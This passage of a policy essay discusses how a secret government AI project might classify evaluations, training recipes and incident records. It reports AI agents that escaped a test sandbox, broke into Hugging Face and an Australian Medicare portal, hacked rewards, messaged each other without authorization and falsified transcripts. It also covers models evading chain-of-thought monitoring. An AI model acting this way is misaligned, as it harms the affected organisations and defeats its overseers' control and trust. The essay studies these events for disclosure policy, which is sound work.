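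- find out whether a model under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

The government's access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and disclosure. Section 3 does not authorize any mandatory license or approval before release.

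The order describes only the benchmarking process as "classified", and it is unclear whether that process includes the threshold for a covered model. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) treats the threshold as classified. It is also unclear whether the assessments that agencies may share with developers include the threshold.

In July, before the framework was ready, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified other gaps. It noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model, and warned that the scheme might miss risks if major developers stayed out, the criteria were too narrow or the reviews were too short. It also noted that federal computers holding sensitive details about many companies' models could attract attackers.

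### The decision not to publish

The agencies had until August 1 to finish the framework. On August 3 a White House official told Axios that they had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official added that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

White House staff went over the framework with companies the next day. Three people familiar with the discussions said the administration did not plan to publish it and would give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order did not require publication. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those at the meeting. Stan (2026), in *A secret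 AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, cites a report that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out.

One criticism was that secrecy favored companies that knew the threshold, because they could plan a model and its release date around it while competitors had to guess. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported critics' concern that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

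Others objected that nobody outside could check the reviews. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said on X that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules", as Forlini reported. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, compared AI companies to banks, whose outside auditors have to know what counts as a violation. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that a hidden evaluation does not help anyone tell an implementation mistake from an unforeseen problem with the model.

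On September 9, a coalition of 28 organizations from the left and right asked the president to publish the framework (Rocco, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework*). They argued in a letter, first reported by Gold (2026) in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, that the government has a responsibility to share "the parameters of the process". The same day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) disclosed that the final copy included no process for reporting incidents to the public, which is one of the few known facts about the framework's contents.

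The White House's main defense was that parts of the evaluation legitimately have to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A Semafor columnist accepted that nobody approves drugs or tests cars in secret, but thought the program might really be useful for warning the government early about new cyberattack and defense capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also suspected there was little to hide yet, because the science of testing models was so immature.

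These arguments mostly concern different elements. The case for secrecy is strong for task items, elicitation methods and exact scores, because an attacker could use them. It is weak for the terms on which companies take part, the way officials choose trusted partners and the program's legal authority, which many of the critics wanted to see. The two sides conflict directly over the threshold. An outside developer needs it to know whether the rules apply, but publishing it would show rivals how much danger the government accepts. Officials could compromise by describing the threshold in words, such as "the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help", and keeping the number secret.

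### The records released and withheld

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, filed a FOIA request for records about the framework on August 7. It sued four federal bodies on September 1, seeking a court order to release the unclassified records by September 30 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

The government soon produced 132 pages. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus posted images of them, with nearly all the text covered by gray blocks. Marcus (2026) explains in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that readers could learn little except that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told him that such secrecy invites corruption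 and leads to mistakes that greater openness could prevent.

In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records, including the text of the framework. The government replied on October 30 that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would withhold all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the index that came with the reply.

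| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | Classified information; a cybersecurity statute; privileged internal communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Privileged internal communications |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 | Classified information; the same statute; confidential business information |

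Officials can withhold information as classified under FOIA only if they have properly classified it under an executive order. The government was therefore claiming that at least part of the framework was classified, although the official quoted in August had spoken as if it were not. The document may quote the secret threshold, or officials may have classified the document after the request arrived. Executive Order 13526 allows that, but only one document at a time and under the direction of the agency's head, deputy head or senior official for classified information.

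The reply's wording raises another doubt, because officials wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. That phrase matches neither the "serious" damage of Secret nor the "exceptionally grave" damage of Top Secret. The letter may just have been loosely drafted, but a guide with a damage statement for every classified line would have supplied the correct phrase.

The government also said it could not separate out any part of the records for release. That is hard to accept for all seven pages of the framework, since the published order already lists the subjects the framework should cover. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims.

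A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10 would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate them, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports Gottheimer's argument that outside testers cannot replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. If officials classify more of a test, outside testers will more often lack the clearances to run it.

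### What the British institute publishes

The US government's civilian testing center, part of the Commerce Department, has also stopped publishing its research. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

AISI has tried several ways of publishing results while withholding details. In a May 2024 update on its evaluations, it reported how five models performed but gave them color names, so readers could see what leading models were capable of without learning which company made each one. It used more than 600 chemistry and biology questions written by experts and kept them private. Later that year, it tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the American center. This time it named the model and reported that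 it solved 36 percent of a set of apprentice-level cyber tasks, compared with 29 percent for the best of the other models tested.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) measures the safeguards on two models, released six months apart, by how long the institute's testers needed to find a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests. They took about ten minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one. The figures show that the safeguards improved without giving attackers a jailbreak to copy. The institute also offers Inspect, its evaluation software, for free, and anyone can use it with their own task items.

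AISI often publishes a margin of error with a score. If a secret project published only the margin, readers could still estimate the score, because it usually sits at or near the middle of the margin. To hide the exact score, officials would have to set score bands before testing and report only the band into which the score fell.

AISI's practice is not a complete model for an AGI project. The institute tests other people's systems, often with access that companies volunteered, so it may withhold a detail to protect a company's business even when releasing it would not threaten national security. A government project would have to give a national security reason for each classified line.

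### Sample entries

The entries below are invented and use bands of 20 percentage points.

| Element | Status | Reason | Expiry event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a. The fact that the project tests its models for a general kind of threat, such as cyberattack or deception | Unclassified | None: other developers can check for the same threat | Not applicable |
| 3b. Task items and answers from an evaluation of help with biological or chemical weapons | Secret | 1.4(h): they show which steps are hardest and how to complete them | December 1, 2051 |
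| 3c. The tools, instructions and extra training that testers use to raise a model's score | Secret | 1.4(e): a rival could use them to get more work out of its own models | A developer outside the project publishes an equivalent method, or December 1, 2031, whichever is sooner |
| 3d. A dangerous-capability score given as a band, such as "60 to 80 percent", with the number of attempts allowed | Unclassified | None: the band shows the level of danger without giving the exact lead | Not applicable |
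| 3e. The exact score behind a band released under 3d | Secret | 1.4(g): it lets a rival measure its distance from the project | The project retires the model, or December 1, 2031, whichever is sooner |

Classification under entry 3b lasts the full 25 years because the steps in making a weapon remain just as dangerous after the project replaces a model. Exact alignment scores need no new entry because entry 2d already leaves descriptions of a model's misbehavior unclassified, and those can include how often it happens.

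Officials should place the edges of the score bands at the thresholds where they act. If they act when a model scores 60 percent, a published band of 60 to 80 percent already shows that the model has crossed the threshold, so announcing that it has done so reveals nothing more about its score. They would also have to publish a band for every model they test, because if they published only the low ones, readers would suspect that any model without a published band had scored high.

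## Training recipes

An evaluation can show other developers that their models may lie about their work, but they need a training recipe to stop the lying. A recipe is a procedure for changing how a model behaves, along with the data and settings that make it work. Recipes are the hardest material to classify because the procedure that teaches a model to follow instructions safely often also makes it useful. For example, a coding assistant that admits it skipped a test is both safer and more useful to programmers than one that hides it.

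### Six elements

In this invented example, the project trains a coding model to stop claiming that it has run tests when it has not. A guide could split the recipe into six elements.

| Element | In this recipe | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral goal or written specification | "The model reports every test it skipped" | Copy the rule |
| Type of method | Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score | Little, because the method is common |
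| Reward or grading design | A program compares the model's report with the computer's log and gives full marks only if they agree | Adapt the program to reward working code |
| Data and environments | 20,000 programming tasks, 3,000 of them impossible to finish | Train a better programmer |
| Hyperparameters and compute | The size and number of training steps, and the chips used | Skip months of trial and error |
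| Measured result | False reports fall from 12 percent of tasks to 2 percent | Learn that the approach is worth trying |

Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training starts. A rival would probably value the coding tasks most, because writing thousands of them with reliable automatic checks takes a long time. The rival could ignore the honesty score and use the tasks to train its own model to write better code.

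Companies already publish their training goals and the types of method they use. In its safety report on o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI says the models learned to reason through reinforcement learning and can consider OpenAI's safety policies when they respond to a risky request. Other developers can try the same approach with their own policies without seeing OpenAI's training data or settings.

### The dispute over human feedback

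In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a score, r. The difference between two scores sets the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

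If A scores two points more than B, the reward model expects people to choose A about 88 percent of the time. Developers then use reinforcement learning to push the original model toward answers for which this quantity is high:

r(answer) − β × log(p(answer) / p₀(answer))

Here p is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, and p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage of training. The second term penalizes the model for drifting too far from where it started, and β sets the size of the penalty. Neither formula has a term for safety. Training makes the model more honest if people choose honest answers, and better at programming if they choose working code.

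RLHF began as alignment research. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games by asking people to choose between short video clips of their behavior. They wanted to teach goals that people can recognize but cannot easily write down as a formula.

In 2022 OpenAI researchers reported using RLHF to make GPT-3 follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI also used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released that November, and the method became a standard part of building commercial assistants.

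Some people working on AI safety thought RLHF had done more harm than good. They argued that it had turned text predictors into profitable products, which attracted money and sped up the development of dangerous systems. They also worried that it hid problems, because a model that learns to please its raters may look aligned when it isn't. Some thought reinforcement learning was riskier than training a model to imitate good examples.

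Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a January 2023 essay. He argued that researchers could not make much progress on harder alignment problems, such as supervising work that people cannot judge, until they had basic solutions working. He answered the charge of speeding up AI by saying that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because imitation worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it anyway as it became more important. He added that holding it back might have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making the change more abrupt when they found out. But he did not think all RLHF research was good, and he rejected treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment.

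*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, written later, a few months after OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model, partly agrees with him. It accepts RLHF and similar techniques as long as they do not dramatically increase a model's capabilities, but objects to using reinforcement learning to make the underlying model more capable. This test depends on the effect of the training, so the same algorithm can pass or fail depending on what the reward measures.

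If other developers would soon have found the method anyway, as Christiano argues, publishing it gave up little lead time but also brought the safety benefits forward only slightly. A classification guide in 2022 could have cleared the formulas and the comparison with GPT-3 for release while restricting the human choices and the reward model. Rivals would then have had to pay for their own raters, which would have slowed but not stopped them.

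### What RAND counts as an insight

RAND, a research organization that often advises the US government, has studied how developers could keep training recipes secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance, deployability or "similar desirable features". The definition covers insights about training a model from scratch, post-training, and running a finished model cheaply or well, but excludes model weights, raw datasets and machine-learning knowledge that is already public.

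By one estimate, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen algorithmic insight can therefore be worth more in some respects than a stolen model, because the thief can apply it to every later model. But the thief also needs chips, data and engineers to use it.

RAND's definition of an insight would include nearly every alignment method. A recipe that makes a model more honest is an insight, for example, because honesty is a desirable feature. The report lists RLHF as an example and says that anyone who obtained it before publication could have greatly improved the "usability and alignment" of any language model they trained. Its other examples include training one model to check another's solutions, which is also a way to supervise AI.

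Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights a developer should protect. Drafters could therefore use the definition to find material that needs a decision, but should not use it as the reason for classifying that material.

The report's account of what makes an insight hard to protect is more useful to them. A small idea is harder to guard than a large engineering system because one person can memorize it. Secrecy also gets harder as more staff need the insight, as copies spread through code, documents and conversations, and as the insight becomes easier for outsiders to infer from the model's behavior. In the invented recipe, an engineer could describe the grading trick in one sentence but couldn't memorize the 20,000 programming tasks, so the project would get more protection for its effort by classifying the tasks.

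RAND consulted twenty experts in AI and security, who consistently ranked human intelligence (spying through people) as their top concern. A foreign agent might draw a researcher into an apparently innocent technical conversation at a conference, or a former employee might not realize that something they remember is secret. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Chinese companies could obtain American methods through insiders and computer intrusions, among other ways. She also warned against assuming that Chinese advances rest only on theft, since China's own researchers are innovative. Drafters who assumed this would overestimate how much lead time secrecy could save.

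The main defense RAND describes is compartmentalization, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. In one of its scenarios, a company has a recipe that needs much less computing power than its competitors' recipes. A researcher choosing training data needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data mix. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At the second of RAND's five security levels, the researcher gets only a summary of what she needs. At the third level, someone authorized to see the recipe writes a sanitized summary and sends it through a channel that records the transfer.

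At the fifth level, the two teams work in separate shielded buildings, and nobody can belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once. Two people must supervise each transfer of a summary on removable media. The company bans remote work on protected insights, restricts travel and may house staff on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that their experts mostly agreed that strong measures were necessary and very costly, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

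Alignment research could suffer more than most work under these rules, because it often needs information from every stage of training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how initial training, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect how easily people can monitor a model's written reasoning. If each stage belonged to a separate top-level compartment, no single researcher would have access to all the information the study needed.

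### Rules about what not to do

Some safety advice reveals very little of a training recipe. Many models now write a chain of thought, in which they work through a problem before answering, and developers check it for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI says it hides the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning. If a grader penalized a model for writing that it planned to cheat, the model could learn to cheat without writing about it. Any developer can adopt this practice. A rival that read this advice would learn only that the project trains reasoning models with automated graders, which it would have guessed.

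A developer can accidentally break the rule against grading the chain of thought. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought in some of the training of its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and mostly agrees with the company's analysis. If a secret project published only the rule, outsiders could not tell whether the project had followed it.

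The rule is also of little use if a model does its important reasoning without writing it down. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers thought this was increasingly true of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning. OpenAI found that models better at predicting text were also better at reasoning without a chain of thought. It expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, though it calls its measures imperfect. A secret project could share that warning in general terms, but an exact score for unwritten reasoning would also show how capable its model was, so it would be better to publish a range.

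OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues that training frontier models without live internet access is the responsible approach for now. A government project could publish this rule while keeping the design of its networks secret.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

A complete recipe is harder to release than a rule, but developers can build and test some recipes entirely on public models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this for ten problems: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing what the user wants) and concealing uncertainty.

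Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, and trained a small public model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then used the score to choose its next attempt. The agents could not train the model on benchmark questions or on answers from a stronger AI system.

For each safety benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

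closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raised a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers took the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, so a method got no credit if it failed to improve one of them. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

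On all ten problems, the agents' top-ranked method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced misbehavior in nearly all of a separate set of simulated conversations. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. On the seven problems they tackled, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

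In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65 percent on a combined alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The best result was trained on about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets.

Chen and colleagues caution that their tests are only proxies for behavior in real use, and they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the broader concern that automated research may contain errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, creating false confidence. Benchmarks reduce that risk for familiar problems but help little with failures that nobody knows how to measure.

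Most of the study would be easy to release from a secret project if staff had used only public models.

| Element | What the study contains | How a secret project could treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral goal | A specific behavior for each of the ten problems | Release |
| Type of method | For sycophancy, 98 percent of methods trained the model on better answers that it had generated itself | Release |
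| Reward or grading design | Combined safety scores and a check for lost capability | Release the design, but withhold any secret test questions |
| Data and environments | Mostly text from the public models, plus about 2,400 examples for early Opus 4.8 | Release data for public models, but classify data made for a secret model |
| Hyperparameters and compute | Settings for each method, and about 30 minutes on one chip | Release settings for public models |
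| Measured result | Scores before and after training | Release |

In experiments, restricting the training objective (the quantity that training tries to improve) mattered more than restricting the data. Larger training sets did not improve scores. If this holds for bigger models, a project could share much of a safety method's value by publishing its objective while keeping the data secret.

Chen and colleagues' capability check excluded methods that made a model worse but allowed any that improved it. A classification reviewer would also need to know whether a method had significantly increased capability, and would want tests of programming and long tasks, which the study did not include.

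The system that runs the agents needs a separate classification decision, because it is not part of any recipe. Someone could replace its safety benchmarks with programming tests and have the agents work on making a model more capable. The code is public, so a secret project would gain little by classifying that version, but it might have good reason to classify a better one.

The study also gives a rough idea of how much secrecy might hinder research inside a project. When the agents working on sycophancy could no longer read one another's results, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

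### Sample entries

These entries are invented. Entry 2d already covers the measured safety result.

| Element | Status | Reason | Expiry event | Could outsiders reproduce the safety result without the withheld parts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4a. The behavioral goal of a recipe, and its type of method if outside researchers have already described it | Unclassified | None: other developers can pursue the same goal | Not applicable | Only roughly, because they would have to choose their own data and settings |
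| 4b. A rule about what staff do not do in training, such as letting graders see the chain of thought | Unclassified | None: the rule reveals almost nothing about how the project makes models capable | Not applicable | Yes, they could compare training with and without the rule on a public model |
| 4c. A complete recipe for a publicly available model, once tests show that it improves safety without significantly increasing capability | Unclassified | None: outsiders can check it without the project's models | Not applicable | Yes |
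| 4d. Training data, environments and grading code made for a project model, unless released under 4c | Secret | 1.4(e): a rival could use them to train a more capable model | An outside developer publishes an equivalent set, or December 1, 2031, whichever is sooner | Usually not |
| 4e. The hyperparameters and computing power used to train a project model | Secret | 1.4(e): they would save a rival months of experiments | The project retires the model, or December 1, 2031, whichever is sooner | Perhaps, but if they failed, they could not tell whether the method or their settings were at fault |

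Officials would need to review entries 4d and 4e as public models improved, since a recipe may not stay ahead of them for long.

The reflection training that Gurnee and colleagues used on Claude Haiku 4.5 could qualify under 4c if staff repeated it on a public model and it did not improve skills such as mathematics. If it worked only on the project's own model, outsiders would know the goal and the reported drop in dishonesty but could not confirm that the training caused the drop. The experiment on early Opus 4.8 has the same problem, because nobody can repeat it without that version of the model.

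When outsiders cannot repeat an experiment, a project can let a few of them inspect it. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to admit four outside groups. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine training data, unreleased models and records of changes made during training. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a cut simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks the agreement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

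A government project could use similar terms, but the assessors would need security clearances to see material covered by 4d or 4e. Readers without clearances would have to decide how far to trust the assessors.

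## Incident data

A training method can work in the laboratory and still fail when the model takes on a longer or harder task. Developers may learn of the failure only from an incident, an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its operators set. The incident record is everything the operators save or write about the incident, including alerts, logs, emails, transcripts of the model's work and any later report. Other developers could use the record to prevent the same failure in their own systems, but if it describes a successful break-in, attackers could use it to repeat the attack.

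### Seven elements

| Element | Do other developers need it to avoid a repeat? | What secrecy might protect |
|---|---|---|
| That something happened | Yes, as a reason to check their own systems | Very little once the affected party has noticed |
| When, and to whom | Dates help them search their logs, but the affected party needs this most | Relations with a foreign government, or the affected party's business |
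| What the system did | Yes, in general terms | How capable the system is |
| The cause | Yes, more than anything else | Training methods |
| The transcripts | A few excerpts, though investigators need them all | Attack steps, training details and the computation used |
| The weakness used | Only if they use the same software or design | A way in, until somebody repairs it |
| The repair | Yes | How the current defenses work |

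Staff usually establish the first three elements long before the cause. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, listed what investigators should find out about such incidents. According to The Decoder, the list includes which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether training had reinforced the behavior. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner. A guide should therefore let staff release the first three elements without waiting for the cause.

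### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing whether its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

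OpenAI set out the sequence of events in a technical report on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging unauthorized messages and noticed that agents had reached the internet |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the test but advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| July 5–6 | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They blocked the known routes and told the software's maker about a flaw |
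| July 7 | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| July 20 | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI told the public |

The July 6 repair did not prevent the break-in, because the agents found other flaws within days. A developer who had learned only about the first flaw could have fixed it and still suffered the same kind of incident. Knowing that agents were looking for ways out, and why, would have been more useful.

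OpenAI (2026) described the test and the reduced safeguards in its first notice, and called its findings preliminary. Three days later the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber and signals intelligence agency, used the incident to alert businesses and government bodies to the risks of AI agents. Defenders could start preparing a month before OpenAI published a full account of the cause, though the notice doesn't prove that anyone avoided an attack.

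Hugging Face published its own account on July 29. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it more technical than OpenAI's, with lines of code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. If a government project caused a similar incident, its classification guide would not bind a private victim, so officials would gain little by classifying facts the victim had found independently and could publish.

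### What the August reports disclosed

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published a joint report on the same day as OpenAI. Three investigators had spent six days at OpenAI.

| Element | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and affected parties | April to July; names most affected companies but calls one "Organization 1" | Almost entirely July 7–13 |
| What the agents did | A technical account of the break-in and of attacks on OpenAI's own systems | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
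| Cause | Impossible tasks, habits learned in training and missed signals | The agents' reasons for taking part; training was outside the agreed scope |
| Transcripts | Conclusions from a review of millions of runs | Findings from about 1,300 transcripts, with short excerpts |
| Weaknesses | Describes several | Describes some, mainly to explain the agents' projects |
| Repair | New limits on internet access, more monitoring and faster shutdown | Outside the agreed scope |

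OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, lists four contributing patterns: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Another developer could respond by removing unsolvable tasks or giving agents an acceptable way to quit, without learning how OpenAI trains its models.

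The outside investigators also corrected part of OpenAI's explanation for the attack. In July OpenAI had said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents could already produce the answers and mostly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents wrongly believed that it would reject answers obtained by cheating. A developer relying on the July account might have focused on keeping answers off the internet, which would have left the main motive in place. OpenAI's August summary also describes agents continuing the attack after they had the answers.

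The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyze it. They found errors in its analysis and could not rule out deliberate deception. They also had no access to the research model behind most of the activity.

OpenAI's and METR's accounts of falsified records are hard to reconcile. OpenAI said that none of the falsification attempts it observed had affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, always in small tests. The two statements may refer to different logs, but outsiders cannot check without the transcripts. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to verify it.

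Forlini noted that OpenAI's technical report left out code, the agents' messages and the exact instructions they were given. The shorter account quotes some of the messages, and METR described the instructions in general terms. OpenAI did not explain why it withheld the name of Organization 1.

Under its agreement with METR and Redwood, OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information except a general description of the terms and scope. It usually cited intellectual property as the reason. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, though the private version of the report had more than a hundred. It also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model, and part of a name that one agent had chosen for itself. METR stated that the report noted every cut that was important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that some of its drafting choices reflected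 a concern that companies might stop inviting investigators, but it stood by its findings.

Intellectual property is not one of the eight permitted reasons for classification, so a government project would need a national security reason for each of these cuts. It could probably give one for the training details, but would find it harder to give one for an agent's name unless the name revealed something else, such as how much computation the agent had.

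### The cost of waiting

OpenAI discovered another incident while reviewing its agents' past activity. On June 19, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, citing documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on September 10.

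That was 83 days after the breach. OpenAI did not notice the breach for up to 54 of those days, so no disclosure rule would have helped during that time. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew about a weakness that the agency had no chance to repair. The company attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names rather than patient records, but somebody else could have found the same weakness and done more with it.

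OpenAI sent the email to a public inbox for security tips. Staff first saw it about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach for nine days. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He told the inquiry that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). By then the company had reported a later breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

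A secret project could easily take longer than OpenAI's 29-day delay. The 30 days that an agency has to rule on a contractor's new information would alone use up that much time. Officials might also want to classify a breach of an ally's computers under reason (d), foreign relations. The guide should specify in advance what staff may tell an affected party and which office will contact that party.

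### Error and vulnerability

Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to conceal error or prevent embarrassment, but reason (g) lets them classify vulnerabilities. The same fact in an incident record can be both embarrassing and useful to an attacker, as with OpenAI's decision on June 27 to let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the decision as one of several times the company missed or failed to act on a warning. A detailed account of the alert might also show an attacker which kinds of activity staff tend to dismiss.

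The ban concerns the official's purpose, so an official with a real security reason can classify an embarrassing fact, and outsiders will struggle to tell which motive mattered more. Private companies can stay silent without giving a reason. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and confirmed it only after Reuters published the story (Nolan, 2026).

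A guide could reconcile the two rules by giving the error and the weakness separate entries. The fact of the incident and its cause, including staff decisions, would be unclassified from the start. The weakness would stay secret until staff repaired it, whereas the nuclear presumption on vulnerabilities does not mention repair. After the repair, anyone who wanted to keep the weakness secret would have to describe the damage an attacker could still do with it. If nobody could, the most likely remaining motive for secrecy would be to avoid embarrassment.

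In the June 27 example, the project could immediately publish the sentence "Staff received a warning about the test and allowed it to continue". It could withhold the description of the activity that set off the alert until it had improved its monitoring. Officials whose decisions appear in the record should not choose what to classify, because they have the most to gain from a broad reading of "vulnerability".

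Withholding a weakness until it is repaired works best for software flaws, which have a definite repair date. A model's tendency to take orders from other agents may persist through several generations. If the guide treated every such tendency as an unrepaired weakness, other developers might never hear of it. The guide should instead allow the tendency to be disclosed as part of an incident's cause and protect only the instructions for exploiting it.

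### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

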